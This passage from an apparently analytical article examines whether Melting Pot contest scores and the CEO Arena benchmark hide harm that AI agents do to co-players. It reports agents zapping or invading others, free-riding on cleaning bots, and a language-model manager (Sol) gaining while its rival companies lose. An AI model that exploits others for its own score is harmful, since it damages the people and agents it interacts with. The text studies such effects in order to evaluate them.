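| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Mostly defend at first, then invade poorly claimed rooms from step 200 |
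| MeltingTeam | Reinforcement learning | Extra training reward for zapping others |

However, low background returns in this game are weak evidence of harm. Players compete for a limited number of walls, so one player's gain is often another's loss. The bots in the four practice scenarios are also either aggressors or idle. Removing an aggressor may be self-defence, and an idle bot claims no walls, so it has little or no return to lose. The organisers suspected that the held-out scenarios were more like the practice ones than they had intended. If so, the lone bot that two agents remove in the video may have been an aggressor or idle.

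In Clean Up, some focal agents lined up at the start to identify their teammates. They then briefly cleaned the river, which got the bots to clean it, and spent the rest of the episode eating apples. The organisers did not consider this necessarily antisocial. The winner's rules had a similar effect because its two designated cleaners left to eat if they saw two or three other players in the water, whether or not those players were bots.

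The contest therefore supports the concern about focal return, though the evidence comes more from the teams' accounts of their strategies than from the published returns. Other Melting Pot studies from 2025 or 2026 have not been checked for background returns.

### The abilities behind the scores

An agent might score highly without harming anyone, for example by being good at finding apples. *Beyond the high score*, the September 2025 reanalysis of the contest, uses a statistical model to separate such general competence from prosocial abilities.

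The organisers had labelled each held-out scenario with up to 16 cooperative demands. Some labels were redundant because partner choice, time pressure and ostracism always occurred together, as did teaching and sanctioning. Keeping one label from each group left 13. The analysis then dropped six more because scores were not lower in the scenarios that had them, on the reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. The remaining seven were reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, being a visitor and dealing with prosocial newcomers.

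For each entry, the model estimates a base chance $\rho$ and seven abilities $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_7$, all between 0 and 1. The predicted score in scenario $i$ is

$$\Lambda_i = \lambda_{i1} \times \lambda_{i2} \times \cdots \times \lambda_{i7}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if demand } j \text{ is present} \\ \rho & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

Because the model multiplies the seven factors, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. Actual scores vary around the prediction. The fitting procedure starts by treating every value of an ability as equally likely, then finds the values that best explain the entry's results. Most entries have 816 scores, because the analysis averages the 80 episodes in each of the 51 scenarios in groups of five. It holds back about a fifth of the scores to test the predictions.

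The next table uses the published estimates for three entries. If a scenario has none of the seven demands, every factor is $\rho$ and the predicted score is $\rho^7$. If reciprocity is the only demand, the reciprocity ability replaces one of the seven factors.

| Entry | Base chance | Reciprocity | Predicted score, no demands | Predicted score, reciprocity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
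| An entry from Team 4 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| An entry from Team 8 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The winner has the highest prediction where none of the demands is present, but a need for reciprocity halves it. Team 4's entry does about equally well with or without that need. Higher-scoring entries generally have higher predictions where none of the demands is present, so *Beyond the high score* suggests that they may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability.

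Part of this result follows from how the model works. The base chance appears in the prediction once for every absent demand, and many demands are rare, so an entry that does well overall will tend to get a high base chance whatever the reason for its success. The estimates also don't account for differences between substrates. The winner did badly in the prisoner's dilemma, so its low reciprocity may partly reflect trouble with that game. The test of the model is also easier than it sounds, because it splits the data by blocks of episodes, so scores from the same scenario can appear in both training and test sets.

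The model uses only focal scores, so it can't show whether high scorers left the background players worse off. The winner's estimated visitor ability is 0.97, so it earned a lot as a visitor, but it could have done so by fitting in with the background players or by exploiting them. A visitor that defects on unconditional cooperators would even get a higher ability estimate than one that cooperates with them.

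### Competing companies in CEO Arena

CEO Arena, the September 2026 benchmark by Yan and colleagues, directly measures both agents' scores and the harm they do to their co-players. Eight companies with identical resources compete for customers over 500 simulated days. An AI agent runs each company and can revise its prices, stock and spending every seven days. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its value at the start. The agents' only instructed objective is to maximise this score.

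Yan and colleagues first ran a market with eight different language models as managers. They then reran it eight times, each time replacing a different model with the same rule-based manager, which follows a fixed operating policy, and keeping the other seven models in their usual places. They did this with three economic seeds, which fix the random events in the market, for a total of 27 markets.

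Comparing the two kinds of market shows how much the model gains over the rule and how it affects the other seven companies. The table shows averages over the three seeds.

| Agent | Own gain over the rule ($ thousand) | Combined effect on seven rivals ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | −98 |
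| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 |

The two most successful agents had opposite effects on their rivals. Sol earned $131,550 more than the rule would have in its place, while its rivals together lost $221,220. Astra earned $116,360 more, and its rivals gained $350,330. A ranking based only on each agent's own results would not show this difference.

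The results don't suggest that successful agents generally do more harm. Of the four agents that beat the rule, two helped their rivals and two hurt them, while three of the four that did worse than the rule hurt their rivals. DeepSeek V4 Pro did by far the most damage and lost money itself. Across all eight agents, the correlation between private gain and effect on rivals is about +0.3, so the more successful agents were, if anything, slightly better for their rivals. With so few agents, this could easily be chance.

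### How stable the effects are

Yan and colleagues also repeated all nine line-ups twice with seed 11. The effects on individual rivals add up to the following totals for the two leading agents.

| Run | Astra's effect on rivals ($ thousand) | Sol's effect on rivals ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 11, main run | +366 | −333 |
| Seed 11, first repeat | −168 | −347 |
| Seed 11, second repeat | +313 | −320 |
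| Seed 29 | +519 | +197 |
| Seed 47 | +167 | −528 |

Sol's effect on its rivals was nearly the same each time with seed 11, but its rivals gained with seed 29. Astra's rivals gained with all three seeds in the main runs but lost $168,000 in one repeat of seed 11. An average over three seeds is therefore a rough guide to what either agent would do in a new market.

Effects on individual rivals vary even more. In the three runs with seed 11, Astra's effect on Doubao was a loss of less than $1,000, a loss of $242,000 and a gain of $29,000. Language models can make different decisions in identical circumstances, and because every company responds to the others for 500 days, a small early difference can change who cuts prices or overspends later. The effect of one agent on another also includes the reactions of the remaining six.

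Even the four pairs, out of 56, whose average effect exceeded its standard deviation may owe this to chance. In these pairs, Astra raised the scores of both DeepSeek models, Sol lowered Sonnet's, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lowered Doubao's. For five results, the condition is equivalent to

$$|t| = \frac{|\text{mean}|}{\text{standard deviation}/\sqrt{5}} > \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$$

If the true effects were all zero and the five results were independent and normally distributed, each pair would have about a 9 per cent chance of meeting the condition. About five of the 56 pairs would then be expected to qualify, and four did. The calculation is only approximate because three of the five results share a seed, and Yan and colleagues don't present the condition as a significance test.

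Whether an agent appears to help or harm its rivals also depends on the reference it is compared with. With seed 11, the direction of the effect was the same against the rule and against the passive manager, which keeps a company's opening policies, for only five of the eight agents. Astra raised its rivals' combined score by $170,000 compared with the rule but lowered it by $152,000 compared with the passive manager. Sol lowered it in both comparisons, by $333,000 and $354,000.

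Sol won more customer orders than Astra in every seed, and its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by spending less. Astra's rivals lost revenue too, but on average they cut their spending by more. Even if the loss to Sol's rivals were stable, it would not necessarily be objectionable, because taking customers from a competitor is part of doing business, and customers may benefit from lower prices or better products. Yan and colleagues' scores exclude the effects on customers.

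CEO Arena shows, in one set of runs, that agents with similar private success can have very different effects on others. It can't show how often this happens in Melting Pot, where the bots don't learn during a test and many of them never retaliate.

### Rerunning the contest entries

The contest entries could provide more direct evidence. The winner's code is public, and the organisers planned to release all the scenarios. AIcrowd packaged each submission with its software, so the organisers may still be able to run the other entries.

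For each entry and scenario, an evaluator could record the externality and how much the focal return differs from the reference. Keeping the scenarios separate would avoid pairing a high score in one game with harm in another. Each of the two values can be positive or negative, which gives four possible combinations.

| Focal return compared with the reference | Bots' return compared with the reference | What the result would suggest |
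|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | The entry gains while the bots lose, and the score rewards it |
| Lower | Lower | The entry harms the bots, but its own score also falls |
| Higher | Higher | The entry raises its score without harming the bots overall |
| Lower | Higher | The entry helps the bots at a cost to its score |

Only the first combination supports the objection that the focal return rewards harm, and only where the bots' loss results from more than fair competition or self-defence. The winner's preference for red resources suggests that its results with unconditional cooperators would fall into this combination, at least compared with a cooperative reference. With grim bots, the same preference would probably put its results in the second combination. If most of the high scorers' harmful results were in the second combination, the focal return would already discourage much of the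 harm, though not in proportion to the bots' losses.

With hand-written entries, an evaluator could also change one rule at a time, for example by comparing the winner with a copy that prefers green resources, or with one that doesn't attack outsiders in Territory: Rooms. Any consistent difference between the copy and the original would be the effect of that rule. Comparing the winner with another team's entry wouldn't isolate that effect, because the two would also differ in other ways.

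Some questions would need new scenarios. If the held-out bots in Territory: Rooms are all aggressive or idle, like those in the practice set, a rerun can't show how the winner treats a peaceful neighbour with territory to lose. The evaluator would have to add bots that claim the walls of their own rooms and leave everyone else's alone.
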